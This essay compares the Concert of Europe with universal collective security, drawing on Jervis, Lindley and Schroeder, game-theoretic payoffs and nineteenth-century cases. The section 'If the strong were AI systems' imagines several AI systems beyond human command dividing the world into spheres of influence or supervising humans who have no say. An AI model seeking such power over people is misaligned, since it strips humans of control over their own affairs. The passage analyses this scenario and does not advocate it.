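# A concert of great powers or universal collective security: two models for order among powerful AI systems

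## Order among powers that answer to no government

A concert of great powers and universal collective security are two ways of keeping peace among states that have no government above them. In a concert, a few leading powers settle major questions together and restrain themselves towards one another. The best-known case is the Concert of Europe, which Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia formed after Napoleon's defeat in 1815 and France joined in 1818. Universal collective security is a pact in which all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. Governments tried it in the League of Nations after the First World War and again, in a modified form, in the United Nations after the Second.

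Both models depend on great powers, meaning states strong enough that no general settlement can hold without their consent. How well either model serves states that cannot defend themselves is disputed. The comparison also bears on artificial intelligence. If several AI systems came to exceed human power, no human government could command them, and people would have to live with whatever order those systems kept among themselves.

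### Why promises are hard to trust

Political scientists call the absence of a common government anarchy, which does not imply chaos. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argued that anarchy can leave states worse off than necessary even when all of them would be content with the status quo. Because no authority can enforce agreements, a policy that benefits every state if all follow it may ruin a state that follows it alone. Leaders also change, and governments cannot bind their successors, so a neighbour that is satisfied now may not stay satisfied.

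Jervis added to this the security dilemma, in which one party's efforts to become safer make others less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such harmless measures. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any other country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began building a large fleet before the First World War, British ministers saw it as a threat to Britain. They often overlooked that the British fleet had long threatened Germany's trade and colonies.

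Jervis also reprinted part of a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage; if Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off; if both built, both would spend a good deal of money and neither's position would change. The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility of neither side doing so.

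The Prisoner's Dilemma makes this kind of reasoning precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to an experiment that Flood and Dresher ran in 1950 to study players who cannot make binding agreements; the story about prisoners came from Albert Tucker. Suppose that two states, North and South, have promised each other not to fortify their common border. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep or break the promise. In each cell below, North's payoff comes first.

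| | South keeps the promise | South breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **North breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The default payoffs in Axelrod's *Play Contexts and Generic Prisoner's Dilemma*, part of the documentation of a software library for simulating the game, are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 5, the temptation payoff, and the cooperating player, the "sucker", gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets a reward of 3. If both defect, each gets the punishment payoff of 1. Any four numbers in the same descending order produce the same dilemma.

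If South keeps the promise, North gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. If South breaks the promise, North gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Breaking is better for North in both cases, and South can reason the same way, so both break the promise and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Exchanging assurances beforehand doesn't change these payoffs. Jervis called defection the only rational response when the game is played once, but noted that this no longer holds if the players expect to meet again indefinitely.

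Outsiders can change the numbers as well. Suppose that other states reliably inflict a loss of 3 on any state that breaks its promise to a partner who kept it. The temptation falls from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 for keeping faith. The game has now turned into the one that Jervis, following Rousseau, called the Stag Hunt: hunters who stay at their posts will trap a stag and eat well, but a hunter who suspects that another is about to run after a rabbit does better to chase one himself. North now wants to keep its promise if it expects South to do so. If it expects South to cheat, it still prefers 1 to 0 and cheats first. Suppose, then, that the other states also support a cheated party, and that their help is worth 2. A state that keeps faith alone now gets 2, more than the 1 it would get by cheating, and keeping the promise is the better choice whatever the partner does. (The sums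 treat the payoffs as amounts. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents, they only rank the outcomes.)

Punishing a member that breaks the rule takes away the gain from cheating, while supporting its victim takes away the fear of being cheated. In Jervis's view, that fear is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. It weighs more on small states, because a large state can survive a broken promise and has time to respond, while a small one may not survive. Jervis therefore expected a world of small states to feel the effects of anarchy much more than a world of large ones.

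### Four ways of keeping order

A *balance of power* arises when states block one another's gains out of separate self-interest, with no shared commitment. Tsagourias and White's *Collective Security* quotes the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who described it as a state of affairs in which "no one potentate be able absolutely to predominate, and prescribe laws to the others". Such an order can be fairly mild. Jervis, in *From Balance to Concert*, observed that wars under a balance of power tend to stop short of total victory and that the loser usually returns to the system soon, because an enemy may later become an ally. But the restraint comes from outside, since a state holds back when others stop it or when it expects them to.

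In an *alliance*, some states promise to defend one another, usually against an outsider. Tsagourias and White distinguish outward-looking associations, which address threats from non-members, from inward-looking ones, which keep the peace among members. Their ancient Greek examples show how the outward-looking kind could harm a weak member. In the Delian League, Athens guaranteed the other cities' freedom, commanded the common forces and enforced the League's rules, even destroying a city that disobeyed.

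A *concert* relies on the great powers to restrain themselves voluntarily. After 1815, Jervis wrote, the major states "did not play the game as hard as they could": they passed up chances to exploit one another's temporary weakness, expecting the others to do the same, and preferred to handle problems jointly. *Concerts as a mode of ordering in world politics* (Humphreys, 2017) defines a concert without relying on nineteenth-century detail. It is an ordering institution under anarchy, centred on great powers that recognise one another as such, and is meant to make war among them rarer and less severe by accommodating their competing interests. Members still compete, and war remains possible. The members select themselves, and each has a recognised right to take part in decisions because the others accept that its strength entitles it to one.

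Sceptics regard a concert as a balance of power with more courteous diplomacy. Humphreys places it somewhere between balancing and a project for reforming the world. A concert is hard to distinguish from a balance of power from outside, since a power that refrains from a conquest may have been deterred or may have restrained itself. Self-restraint is clearest when a power declines a gain that nobody would have stopped it from taking.

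On Humphreys's account, a concert provides order rather than equality or justice. This matters a good deal for the weak, because a settlement that prevents a war between two great powers succeeds even if it harms a third, smaller state. At its worst, a concert may be a cartel, in which rivals agree to stop competing and this harms those they deal with.

*Universal collective security* includes every power. Stromberg, in *Collective Security*, defines it as a plan for maintaining peace through an organisation of sovereign states that pledge to defend each other against attack, and adds that people later applied the name to narrower arrangements such as NATO, the Western military alliance. Its distinguishing feature, identified in The National Interest's *The Illusions of Collective Security*, is that members undertake to act against one of their own. A small ancient precedent was the religious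 league at Delphi, whose members, according to Tsagourias and White, swore not to destroy any member city and to take revenge on any member that broke the oath. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a similar plan for all of Europe, with a senate to declare the common enemy and a joint commander to fight it. Frederick the Great mocked the plan for lacking Europe's consent.

Four questions separate the arrangements.

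| | Who decides? | Who enforces? | Who is protected? | Against whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balance of power** | Each state for itself | Any state whose own interests are at stake | Nobody by right; in effect, the independence of the strong | A state that threatens to dominate the rest |
| **Alliance** | The allies, often under the strongest | The allies | The allies | An outsider, often known in advance |
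| **Concert** | The great powers jointly | The great powers | The great powers, from war with one another; the weak where the powers agree on it | Anyone who upsets the settlement |
| **Universal collective security** | All members, under a rule fixed beforehand | All members | Every member | Any member that attacks another |

Real institutions mix the two models. The United Nations, for instance, combines a general promise of collective action with a council in which five powers have permanent seats.

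### One attack under each arrangement

In a hypothetical world of five strong states and twenty weak ones, either a weak neighbour or one of the five strong states could invade a weak state.

Under a balance of power, a state attacked by a weak neighbour can expect help only if its fate matters to one of the five great powers. If it holds a harbour that one of them wants to keep from a rival, help may arrive quickly. Otherwise the five have no reason to intervene. An invasion by one of the five worries the other four more, because conquest would strengthen a competitor, and they may well fight. But their aim is to stop the competitor from growing relative to themselves, and they can achieve that with less effort if each takes a comparable piece of some other weak state. This preserves the balance, but leaves five weak states smaller or gone.

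In an alliance system, a victim's protection depends on whether it has a treaty, and with whom. A strong ally will easily deter a weak neighbour. But if the invader is one of the five, the ally faces a war with an equal for the sake of a small partner, and will be strongly tempted to claim that the treaty does not apply. A weak state without a treaty has no claim on anyone's help. Melos was in this position when it refused to submit to Athens, and the Athenians replied that the strongest always rule.

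In a concert, the five would meet. They can settle a quarrel between two weak states quickly and impose the result. They might restore the victim's border, or move it if a different line suited them better, and the victim might have no seat at the meeting. When the invader is one of the five, it takes part in the decision. The other four can press it to withdraw, and it has something to lose if the concert breaks up. They can also let it keep part of what it took, since a concert exists to accommodate its members. To rule this out in advance, the powers can give the weak state a guarantee, a promise to defend a party that cannot defend itself. The guarantee then depends on their willingness to enforce it against one of themselves.

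Under universal collective security, all 23 remaining states owe the victim help in both versions. If the invader is a weak neighbour, the difficulty is mostly free-riding, which means enjoying the protection of an arrangement while leaving the burden to others. Any one of the five strong states could stop the invader alone, but each of the 23 would rather somebody else sent the troops. If the invader is strong, the 23 consist of four strong states and nineteen weak ones. Unless the nineteen can muster real strength between them, the victim's protection depends mostly on how ready the four are to go to war.

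An attack by a weak neighbour is thus a poor test of either a concert or a pact, because both have more than enough strength to resist it. An attack by a strong state is the serious test, and both may then depend on the same four states. In a concert, the four have promised restraint and consultation chiefly to fellow members, including the invader, whereas under the pact they have promised the victim that they will act.

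### If the strong were AI systems

In the AI version of the question, the few leading AI systems whose capabilities no coalition could ignore take the place of the five powers, and humans take the place of the twenty weak states. This is hypothetical, since companies run today's AI systems and are subject to the law of states. No concert or pact exists among AI systems acting on their own account, and it is not settled who or what its members would be. So evidence has to come from what great powers did to weaker peoples, from formal arguments like the one about North and South, and from how present AI agents behave towards each other. None of these can replace the others. A game can show that a promise is fragile, but neither it nor Austria's conduct in the 1820s can show how an actual AI system will behave.

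In a concert of leading AI systems, a few powers, each able to check the others, might agree to leave humans unharmed and hold each other to it. But they could also divide the world into spheres of influence, areas where one power can act without interference from the others. A universal pact would in principle oblige every member to protect humans, but members would have to be willing to do so even against a system as strong as themselves.

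Whether either model would "protect humans" depends on what the phrase covers. It can mean that people survive, that they keep what they own, including land, savings and the resources they live on, or that they have a say over their own affairs. A weak state may come through a crisis with its population unhurt but lose a third of its territory, or keep all its territory but lose the right to choose its government. Metternich, the Austrian statesman of the Concert period, justified the second outcome. According to a historian's summary that Jervis reproduces, he argued that a false step in one state's internal affairs may disturb its neighbours and thereby interfere in their affairs, so every sovereign of a great power has a duty, in the name of the independence of all states, to supervise the governments of the smaller ones.

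Humans under the care of leading AI systems could be in the same position, safe and well supplied while the systems make the decisions. Some people would accept that arrangement. It is less stable than it looks, because people without a say have no means of their own to object if the systems later withdraw the supplies or the safety.

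## How the Concert of Europe restrained the great powers

The Concert of Europe grew out of a wartime alliance. By early 1814 Napoleon had lost the battle of Leipzig but was still dangerous. According to Cannon, in *Chaumont, treaty of*, Britain's foreign secretary, Castlereagh, worried that Napoleon might break up the coalition by making a separate peace with one of the eastern powers. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia therefore signed the Treaty of Chaumont in March. In the text printed in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, each of the four promised to keep 150,000 men in the field against France, not counting garrisons, and not to negotiate with France alone. Britain also promised five million pounds for 1814, split equally among the other three.

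Part of the Treaty of Chaumont covered the peace that would follow the war. If France attacked one of the four allies within the next twenty years, the other three would each send 60,000 men, ready to fight within two months. Britain could send hired foreign troops instead, or pay £20 a year for every missing infantryman and £30 for every missing cavalryman. Terms this exact made it hard for a government to claim later that it had misunderstood its promise. But Chaumont was an alliance against a known outsider, France, and it did not regulate how the four allies treated one another.

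When Napoleon returned to power in 1815, the four powers renewed their pledge of 150,000 men each. On 20 November, after his defeat at Waterloo, they signed both a peace with France and a treaty of Quadruple Alliance among themselves. Most of the alliance treaty's seven articles again dealt with France. The four agreed to keep Bonaparte's family from the throne, consult if revolution broke out again, and supply 60,000 men each if the French attacked the allied army of occupation. But in Article VI they also agreed to "renew their Meetings at fixed periods" to discuss their common interests and the measures that would best preserve the peace of Europe.

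The Concert's legal basis was a single clause about meetings, for which the four powers set no dates and created no permanent staff. The treaty committed 240,000 men against France if it broke the peace, but it provided only for a meeting if one of the four did so, even by attacking another.

France gained its seat in 1818, three years after its defeat at Waterloo, at the congress of Aix-la-Chapelle (now Aachen). According to the papers of the congress, which Hansard printed the following year, the four powers agreed on 9 October to withdraw their troops from France by the end of November, two years before the peace treaty's deadline. They also fixed the sum that France still owed at 265 million francs. On 4 November they invited the French minister, the Duke of Richelieu, to join their present and future deliberations, and he accepted eight days later.

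All five powers signed a protocol on 15 November that ended meetings at fixed periods. They would instead arrange a time and place for each meeting. They also promised to meet about the affairs of other European states only if those states formally invited them to, and to let those states take part. On paper, this gave weaker states some control over whether the great powers discussed their future.

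### The working rules

Three habits of procedure, in Jervis's account, made it harder or less rewarding for one great power to exploit another.

One restraint was consultation. The powers regarded a change to the status quo as legitimate only after they had all agreed to it, often at a conference. A government that needs the approval of four rivals has to limit what it asks for. The practice also had dangers, because a majority could use a conference to put pressure on a member, or one power could use it to present a private aim as a European one. Britain often refused to attend for these reasons. George Canning, who succeeded Castlereagh in 1822, joked that conferences were useless when the powers agreed and dangerous when they did not.

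The great powers also negotiated jointly with outsiders, above all with Turkey. This put more pressure on the Turks, who were skilled at resisting it. Jervis thought the effect on the powers themselves mattered at least as much. When they negotiated together, each could see that the others were not arranging a private advantage, and each was readier to limit its own demands. Turkey gained nothing from this reassurance and lost the chance to play one power off against another.

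Finally, the powers wrote promises of self-denial into their treaties, especially those concerning smaller states. When Britain, France and Russia joined to force Turkey to accept Greek independence, they renounced "any augmentation of territory, any exclusive influence, or any commercial advantage" that other nations could not equally obtain. All five powers made a similar declaration about Belgium. Jervis conceded that repetition may have made these promises a ritual, but he thought that no government could break them lightly. As their wording shows, the promises chiefly protected the powers from one another. Under the Greek clause, a power could not take a trading privilege for itself alone, but it could take one that was open to everyone. The smaller state benefited to the extent that the promises kept any one power from seizing its land.

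### Why restraint paid after a great war

No court or police force enforced these rules. To explain why governments kept them, Jervis looked at when concerts had formed. He counted only three in modern history. The first lasted from 1815 to 1854. The other two, in 1919–20 and 1945–46, were very brief and arguably never really came into being. All three followed a major war against a hegemon, a state that had threatened to dominate all the others.

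A war of this kind undermines two assumptions behind the balance of power. The first is that any state can ally with any other as its interests require. Years of fighting side by side leave the victors with unusually close ties, and they regard the defeated state as abnormally aggressive and so a poor partner. The second is that governments treat war as an ordinary tool of policy. After more than twenty years of war and the upheaval it brought, the victors of 1815 were reluctant to fight again for anything but their most vital interests.

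In Prisoner's Dilemma terms, the war had changed all four payoffs. Mutual hostility had become much worse for the victors, because France could exploit a serious quarrel among them and they might have to fight the whole war again. Statesmen also believed that wars and revolutions caused each other. Humiliating a rival too thoroughly might bring down its government and start a revolt that spread across the border, so even successful aggression could end up harming the aggressor. The powers largely stopped stirring up revolution in unfriendly countries. Britain and France feared unrest less than the three eastern monarchies did, but they too feared its extreme forms.

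Mutual cooperation had also become more valuable. Each victor might need the others against France, so it wanted them strong and willing to meet their obligations. The powers also had less to gain by cheating. The victors had few reasons to overturn peace terms they had written themselves, and the terms for France were moderate enough that it was not deeply dissatisfied. A power that cheated could expect opposition from others that valued the Concert, including some with no direct stake in the quarrel.

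The fourth change was that if one power exploited another's cooperation, the others would probably support the injured party, or at least not add to its troubles. Jervis called this a "safety net". Because a state had less to fear from betrayal, it could take more risks to cooperate.

The powers also had better warning of each other's plans, because they met often and spoke more frankly than diplomats usually do. Statesmen were often willing to say what they planned even when they knew the others would object, so they could learn the response before acting and drop a plan if that response would have done them too much harm. They gave up surprise and ran the risk that another power would bluff them into dropping a plan it would not have fought to stop. But if states can detect cheating and answer it quickly, no one can exploit a partner for long. Jervis contrasted this openness with German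 strategy before 1914, which relied on presenting others with faits accomplis. The other governments did not know that German mobilisation meant war, so they could not make the threats that might have prevented war.

Expectations also reinforced restraint. A government that knew its own reasons for holding back could assume that the others shared them. Governments felt less pressure to strike while conditions were favourable, because nobody expected war soon. But Jervis warned that a state will be tempted to cheat if it is sure its partner has to cooperate, since it then expects no retaliation. Each state's restraint therefore has to be conditional, and the others have to know that it is.

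Jervis used the failures after the two world wars to show which conditions had mattered in 1815.

| Condition | After 1815 | After 1919 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A former enemy that the victors must contain together** | France, still whole and strong | Germany, still whole | Absent: with Germany divided, each superpower could manage its own part |
| **More than two major powers** | Five from 1818 | In doubt: the United States and Russia withdrew, leaving Britain and France | Absent: only two |
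| **Members able to survive a few betrayals** | Largely present | Weak: France wanted a British guarantee and did not get one | Absent: the Soviet Union was too weak to run the risk |

The number of powers matters because, if there are only two, no third party can help a betrayed power. Strength matters because a weak state may not survive even one betrayal. This problem would be acute for AI systems if a first strike between them could be decisive. Jervis added that states need time to respond once they detect cheating, and that the defeated power must be able to accept the settlement. Germany could not do so after 1918, when public opinion in the victorious countries demanded a harsh peace.

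Jervis's theory fits the one concert that lasted, but it rests on only three cases. He acknowledged that the collapse after 1919 also seemed to contradict it, since Germany was still whole and the victors still had reason to fear it. He attributed the American and Russian withdrawals to domestic causes, which a theory about the structure of the international system does not cover. His conditions are better understood as helping a concert than as guaranteeing one.

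### The repeated game in numbers

Jervis described how the payoffs changed but gave no figures. Nobody has measured how much Austria, for example, valued peace in 1815, but hypothetical numbers can illustrate how much such changes can matter.

Suppose two powers play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. Let *T*, *R* and *P* be the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs, as in the game between North and South. The discount factor, *d*, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1 and is low when a government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

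A power that keeps faith for ever receives *R* in each round. Its total is *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which comes to *R*/(1 − *d*). A power that cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, for a total of *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Keeping faith is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom is the drop in payoff from the round in which a power cheats to the rounds of mutual hostility that follow. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is 2/4, so *d* must be at least 0.5. On Jervis's account, a great war reduces the gain from cheating, increases the gain from cooperation and makes hostility much worse. If the payoffs become 4, 3.5 and 0, the fraction is 0.5/4 and the threshold falls to 0.125. Players who discount the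 future only because the game may end then need just a one-in-eight chance of another round to support cooperation, instead of an even chance.

| Situation | *T* | *R* | *P* | Lowest *d* that supports cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary rivalry** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Ordinary rivalry, with cheating undetected for two rounds** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| **Just after a great war** | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
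| **Halfway back to ordinary rivalry** | 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

Late detection raises the threshold because the cheater collects *T* twice before the other side responds. The condition then applies to *d*² instead of *d*, so the threshold for *d* rises from 0.5 to its square root, about 0.71. Frequent meetings and frank notice lower the threshold by shortening the time in which a cheater can profit.

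The formula assumes that both powers start by cooperating, so it leaves out the payoff to a power whose partner betrays it. A government that doubts its partner has to count the possible loss from betrayal. With the ordinary payoffs and a discount factor of 0.8, cooperating with a faithful partner brings a total of 15 and cheating brings 9, so trust gains 6. If the partner always cheats, a government that trusts it does worse in the first round than it would under mutual hostility. When this loss is 1, trust is worthwhile if the chance that the partner is faithful is at least one in seven. When the loss is 12, a near-disaster, the chance must be at least two in three. If other powers come to the victim's aid and reduce the loss from 12 to 3, a chance of one in three is enough, so a government can reasonably trust some partners it would otherwise be reckless to trust.

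This kind of cooperation is self-enforcing because each side keeps its commitments out of self-interest, with no authority above them. But the same game has another self-enforcing outcome, in which both sides cheat from the start because each expects the other to. The payoffs can therefore make restraint possible, but they don't guarantee it. They also don't show whether the statesmen of 1815 were calculating or had come to believe that some actions were unacceptable.

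### Shared norms or power politics

Historians and political scientists disagree on that last point. Lindley, in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, divides them into optimists and pessimists. Optimists believe that the great powers followed real norms by showing moderation, compensating one another when borders had to change, consulting before acting and considering the general equilibrium of Europe. The historian Paul Schroeder went furthest, calling the result a revolution in international politics. Jervis is also an optimist, though less firmly than Schroeder. He argues that the Concert's norms took on moral value because the Concert had served its members' interests so well.

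The pessimists see ordinary power politics conducted by skilled diplomats. Korina Kagan studied how the powers handled the Eastern Question, the rivalry over the weakening Ottoman Empire, between 1821 and 1841. She found them pursuing their own advantage so much that she rejected the Concert as evidence that security institutions restrain states. Matthew Rendall attributed Russia's conduct during the Greek revolt to the balance of power, though he accepted that the great powers were content with the status quo.

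Lindley takes a position between the two. He asked whether meeting as a group gave governments better information about one another's intentions and strength, and whether this helped keep the peace. There was reason to expect that it would, since five states that can only talk in pairs need ten meetings before each has spoken to every other. Metternich also expected to achieve more in a few days with Castlereagh than in six months of letters.

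For comparison, Lindley chose a crisis from before the Concert, the first partition of Poland in 1772. The region and most of the powers were the same as in the later cases, and the stakes were similar. Russia was winning a war against Turkey, Austria feared that it would be drawn in, and Prussia feared a general war. Through a long series of bilateral talks and manoeuvres, the three agreed to take land from Poland instead. Lindley concluded that great powers could reach a complicated joint settlement without meeting together, but that it took them about three years. A conference would probably have produced the same bargain sooner.

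He then examined five crises between 1814 and the 1830s: Poland and Saxony, Naples, Spain, Greece, and Belgium. In each he looked for the turning points and asked whether information from the meetings had caused them. Overall, he found that meetings made coercive bargaining quicker. The clearest case was in January 1815, during the dispute over Poland and Saxony, when Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance and Castlereagh let the tsar know of it the next day. Russia soon began to press for a compromise. Before the powers began meeting together, forming the alliance and getting news of it to the tsar would have taken far longer.

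Lindley found moderate evidence that meetings gave the powers more information and that better information prevented miscalculation. Clearer positions often raised tension before they lowered it, because governments learned how far apart they were. He found hardly any evidence that the meetings calmed unfounded fears. This counts against the part of Jervis's theory that says frank communication kept states from exaggerating the threats they faced. The threats in these crises were mostly real, and the powers learned from the meetings who would fight.

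The study has weaknesses. It uses only one earlier crisis for comparison, and the powers of 1815 differed from those of 1772 in other ways besides their habit of meeting, having just come through the Napoleonic Wars. Much of the important bargaining over Belgium took place in Paris, outside the London conference. Lindley also stated that the Concert increased information in four of the five crises, but when he discussed Naples and Spain in detail, he doubted that it had added much to ordinary diplomacy.

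Lindley's conclusion that meeting together was the Concert's only significant norm is harder to square with his own evidence. He found that in the Greek crisis the rule against acting alone affected what Russia did and produced an outcome that would not have occurred without it. Tsar Alexander decided by mid-1822 not to fight Turkey. Schroeder regarded this as the simplest example of a state giving up material gains for a principle, while Henry Kissinger thought Metternich had duped Alexander. Lindley placed the truth somewhere between the two, and noted that Metternich had appealed to the Concert's norms as part of a campaign of deception. But that appeal could only work on a ruler who took those norms seriously.

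On this evidence, the optimists' larger claims are too strong. Governments that had fought together against Napoleon threatened one another with war within months of his first defeat, and again in the 1830s. But the pessimists struggle to explain why the powers kept accepting a duty to consult that sometimes put them at a disadvantage. A power could bargain hard over its share and still believe that it should not act alone. How much this belief restrained a power depended on who held office and how much the other powers were prepared to risk.

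### Decline

Jervis argued that concerts decay because the conditions that produced them pass. The victors' fear of the old enemy fades when it behaves normally, and a generation without experience of the war takes over. Friction also builds up among the members, as each remembers the times it held back and overlooks or explains away the times others did. The payoffs above drift from 4, 3.5 and 0 back towards 5, 3 and 1, and cooperation requires the members to care more and more about the future.

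The first open break came at Troppau in 1820, when Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to use force against states that had changed their governments by revolution. They signed the document while Britain's representative was away in Vienna, and Britain refused to accept it. After the congress of Verona in 1822, Britain's foreign secretary, George Canning, welcomed the division, writing "Every nation for itself and God for us all." The regular congresses soon ended, but the powers still held conferences on particular crises, including a long one in London over Belgium. In 1840, however, four of them excluded France when they settled a war between the Ottoman sultan and his viceroy in Egypt, and France threatened war before it gave way.

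In the late 1840s, a dispute over influence in Spain ended the good relations between Britain and France. Jervis saw in this the danger of believing a partner has no choice. The French prime minister assumed that British leaders would not contemplate a lasting break, and many in Britain assumed that the French would soon get over their loss. In 1854 the two countries joined Turkey in the Crimean War against Russia, the first war between great powers since Napoleon's defeat.

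The long peace before that war is the Concert's most impressive achievement, but how much of that peace the Concert caused is uncertain. The historian W. N. Medlicott argued that "it was peace that maintained the Concert, and not the Concert that maintained peace." Jervis accepted that the dread of war was probably a necessary condition, but he did not think it sufficient, because the security dilemma remains and a government that wants peace may still not know how to keep it.

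Scholars date the end of the Concert differently because they use different criteria. Those who look for close unity among the powers see its best years end around 1822, and Lindley judged that its influence had waned by the 1830s. Schroeder and Richard Elrod regarded the Crimean War as the end, since it destroyed the peace among the members. K. J. Holsti and Paul Gordon Lauren held that the Concert lasted until the First World War. The great powers continued to meet, and at the Congress of Berlin in 1878 they forced Russia to accept less than it had won from Turkey in battle. Jervis declined to use the name for this later period because the powers had not changed their pursuit of self-interest enough to deserve it. Even the expectation of consultation had weakened by late July 1914, when French statesmen learned with alarm that Austria and Germany would not let the other powers take part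 in settling Austria's dispute with Serbia.

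## What the Concert did to states and peoples outside it

The great powers did not fight one another between 1815 and 1854, but many of their agreements concerned other people's land and governments. Some ended in partition, in which the powers divided a weaker state's territory. Others ended in coercion, in which the state survived but the powers forced a change in its government. In a few cases the powers protected a weaker state, using their strength to make or keep it independent. The same governments did all three, sometimes at the same time. In 1831 the five powers were guaranteeing Belgium's independence while one of them, Russia, was crushing a revolt for independence in Poland.

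### Partition: Poland and Saxony

The first partition of Poland, in 1772, predated the Concert. Poland was officially sovereign and neutral, but Russia controlled it in practice, and Polish rebels wanted to end that control. In 1768 Russian troops pursued rebels into a Turkish-held town, and Russia and Turkey went to war. By 1770 Russia had occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, two Turkish principalities on Austria's frontier, and Austria feared being dragged into the war. According to Lindley, Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia would return the principalities to Turkey and take part of Poland as compensation, and Austria and Prussia would take parts of Poland too. Austria resisted for several months, until Russia and Prussia offered it a larger share.

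The three powers avoided a war with one another over provinces that were not Poland's by taking a third of Poland's territory and half its population, according to Lindley's figures. By 1795 they had taken the rest.

The Congress of Vienna reopened the question of Poland in 1814. Napoleon had set up a Duchy of Warsaw on Polish land, which 200,000 Russian soldiers now occupied, and Tsar Alexander wanted to keep it. Prussia had once owned part of the duchy, so Alexander offered Prussia the Kingdom of Saxony instead, though the king of Saxony wanted to keep it. When Talleyrand, the French representative, appealed to existing treaties, Alexander replied, "What do you think are all your parchments and treaties to me?" He added that if the king of Saxony refused to abdicate, the king would be taken to Russia and die there.

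Britain and Austria objected, mainly for their own security. Both feared Russian power in the middle of Europe, and Austria did not want a much longer border with Prussia. Castlereagh suggested that Prussia take only part of Saxony, with compensation elsewhere. On 30 December Prussia's chief minister, Hardenberg, answered that refusing Prussia the whole kingdom would amount to a declaration of war. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed their secret treaty, each promising 150,000 men if one of them was attacked. Once the tsar learned of it, he stopped backing Prussia's full claim. Prussia settled for two-fifths of Saxony and some land on the Rhine, while Russia kept most of the duchy. The king of Saxony kept his crown and the rest of his territory because other powers did not want Prussia to have them.

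No power was prepared to do as much for the Poles. Castlereagh and Talleyrand argued in principle for an independent Poland, but Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, argues that nobody believed in it, with good reason. The plan that the Polish prince Adam Czartoryski had put to the tsar in 1813 would have joined Poland permanently to Russia as its junior partner, so restoring Poland would have strengthened the neighbour that the others feared most. The partitioning powers promised instead to respect Polish nationality and to administer their Polish lands separately. Schroeder calls these arrangements unsatisfactory from the start, though he thinks they did something to help Polish nationality survive. No outside power enforced them, and none intervened when Russia put down the Polish revolt of 1830.

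### Coercion: Naples and Spain

In January 1820 a military revolt in Spain brought in a liberal constitution, and in July another revolt forced the same constitution on the king of Naples. The revolutionaries in both countries wanted limits on royal power, and neither country had attacked anyone.

Austria, Russia and Prussia answered with the Troppau Protocol of 19 November 1820. It provided that a state would automatically leave the European alliance if it changed its government by revolution and so might threaten others. The allied powers would bring it back by friendly negotiation if possible and by coercion if not. Collective security usually treats an attack on a neighbour as the offence, but the protocol also made a change of constitution an offence because it might endanger other states.

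The powers met again in January 1821 at Laibach, now Ljubljana, and invited King Ferdinand of Naples to mediate between his subjects and the states that their revolution had alarmed. The invitation seemed to follow the powers' 1818 agreement to let smaller states take part in meetings about their own affairs. Castlereagh welcomed it because it implied negotiation. But once Ferdinand had left Naples, he repudiated the commitments he had made to his people under duress, and the congress approved an Austrian invasion. Austrian troops occupied Naples and then suppressed a revolution in Piedmont. The right to a hearing did little for the Neapolitan constitutionalists, because Ferdinand spoke for Naples and he wanted the invasion.

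In Spain the powers worried about one another at least as much as about the revolution. Alexander offered to march a Russian army across Europe to put down the revolution. The offer alarmed Austria, and Metternich supported a French invasion partly to keep the Russians at home. France invaded in April 1823 and restored King Ferdinand VII.

Britain dissented both times, but within limits. Castlereagh objected less to Austria's action in Naples than to the general right of intervention used to justify it, and he accepted that unrest in Italy was Austria's immediate concern. Canning opposed the invasion of Spain, but the assurances he obtained from France were about territory. France promised that the invasion would be temporary and that it would respect Portugal's independence. Britain did not fight for either constitution, and both were lost.

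### Protection: Greece and Belgium

The Greeks rebelled against Turkish rule in 1821 to win independence, and for several years the powers left them to fight alone. Both sides committed massacres. According to Lindley, the rebels killed more than a third of the 40,000 Turks in southern Greece, and the Turks killed the Greek Patriarch of Constantinople at the door of his cathedral. Russia saw itself as the protector of Orthodox Christians and was ready to intervene. Metternich and Castlereagh wanted to keep Russia out of the Balkans, so they tried to persuade Tsar Alexander that the Greeks were dangerous revolutionaries whom the Sultan was entitled to suppress. Alexander's restraint in 1822, which admirers of the Concert regard as one of its finest moments, left the Greeks without their most likely protector.

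Their position changed when Egypt, whose ruler was the Sultan's vassal, came close to crushing the revolt. Schroeder explains in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914* that Britain, Russia and France intervened together to end the fighting by diplomacy and to prevent any of the three from acting alone or expanding. The plan went wrong when their fleets destroyed the Turkish and Egyptian ships in battle, and Russia then won a war against Turkey. But Russia left the Sultan on his throne, and the three allies negotiated the creation of an independent Greek kingdom, which they went on to supervise.

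Belgium did more to bring about its own success. In 1815 the powers had joined it to the Dutch Netherlands to form a stronger barrier against France. The Belgians rebelled in August 1830 and declared independence in October. The Dutch king asked every great power except France for military help. Russia was willing, but a revolt in Poland that November tied its army down. France feared British or Prussian troops in Belgium, the others feared French ones, and all of them feared intervention more than they disliked the rebellion. At a conference in London the powers agreed to the separation, and by late January 1831 they had specified Belgium's borders and guaranteed its independence.

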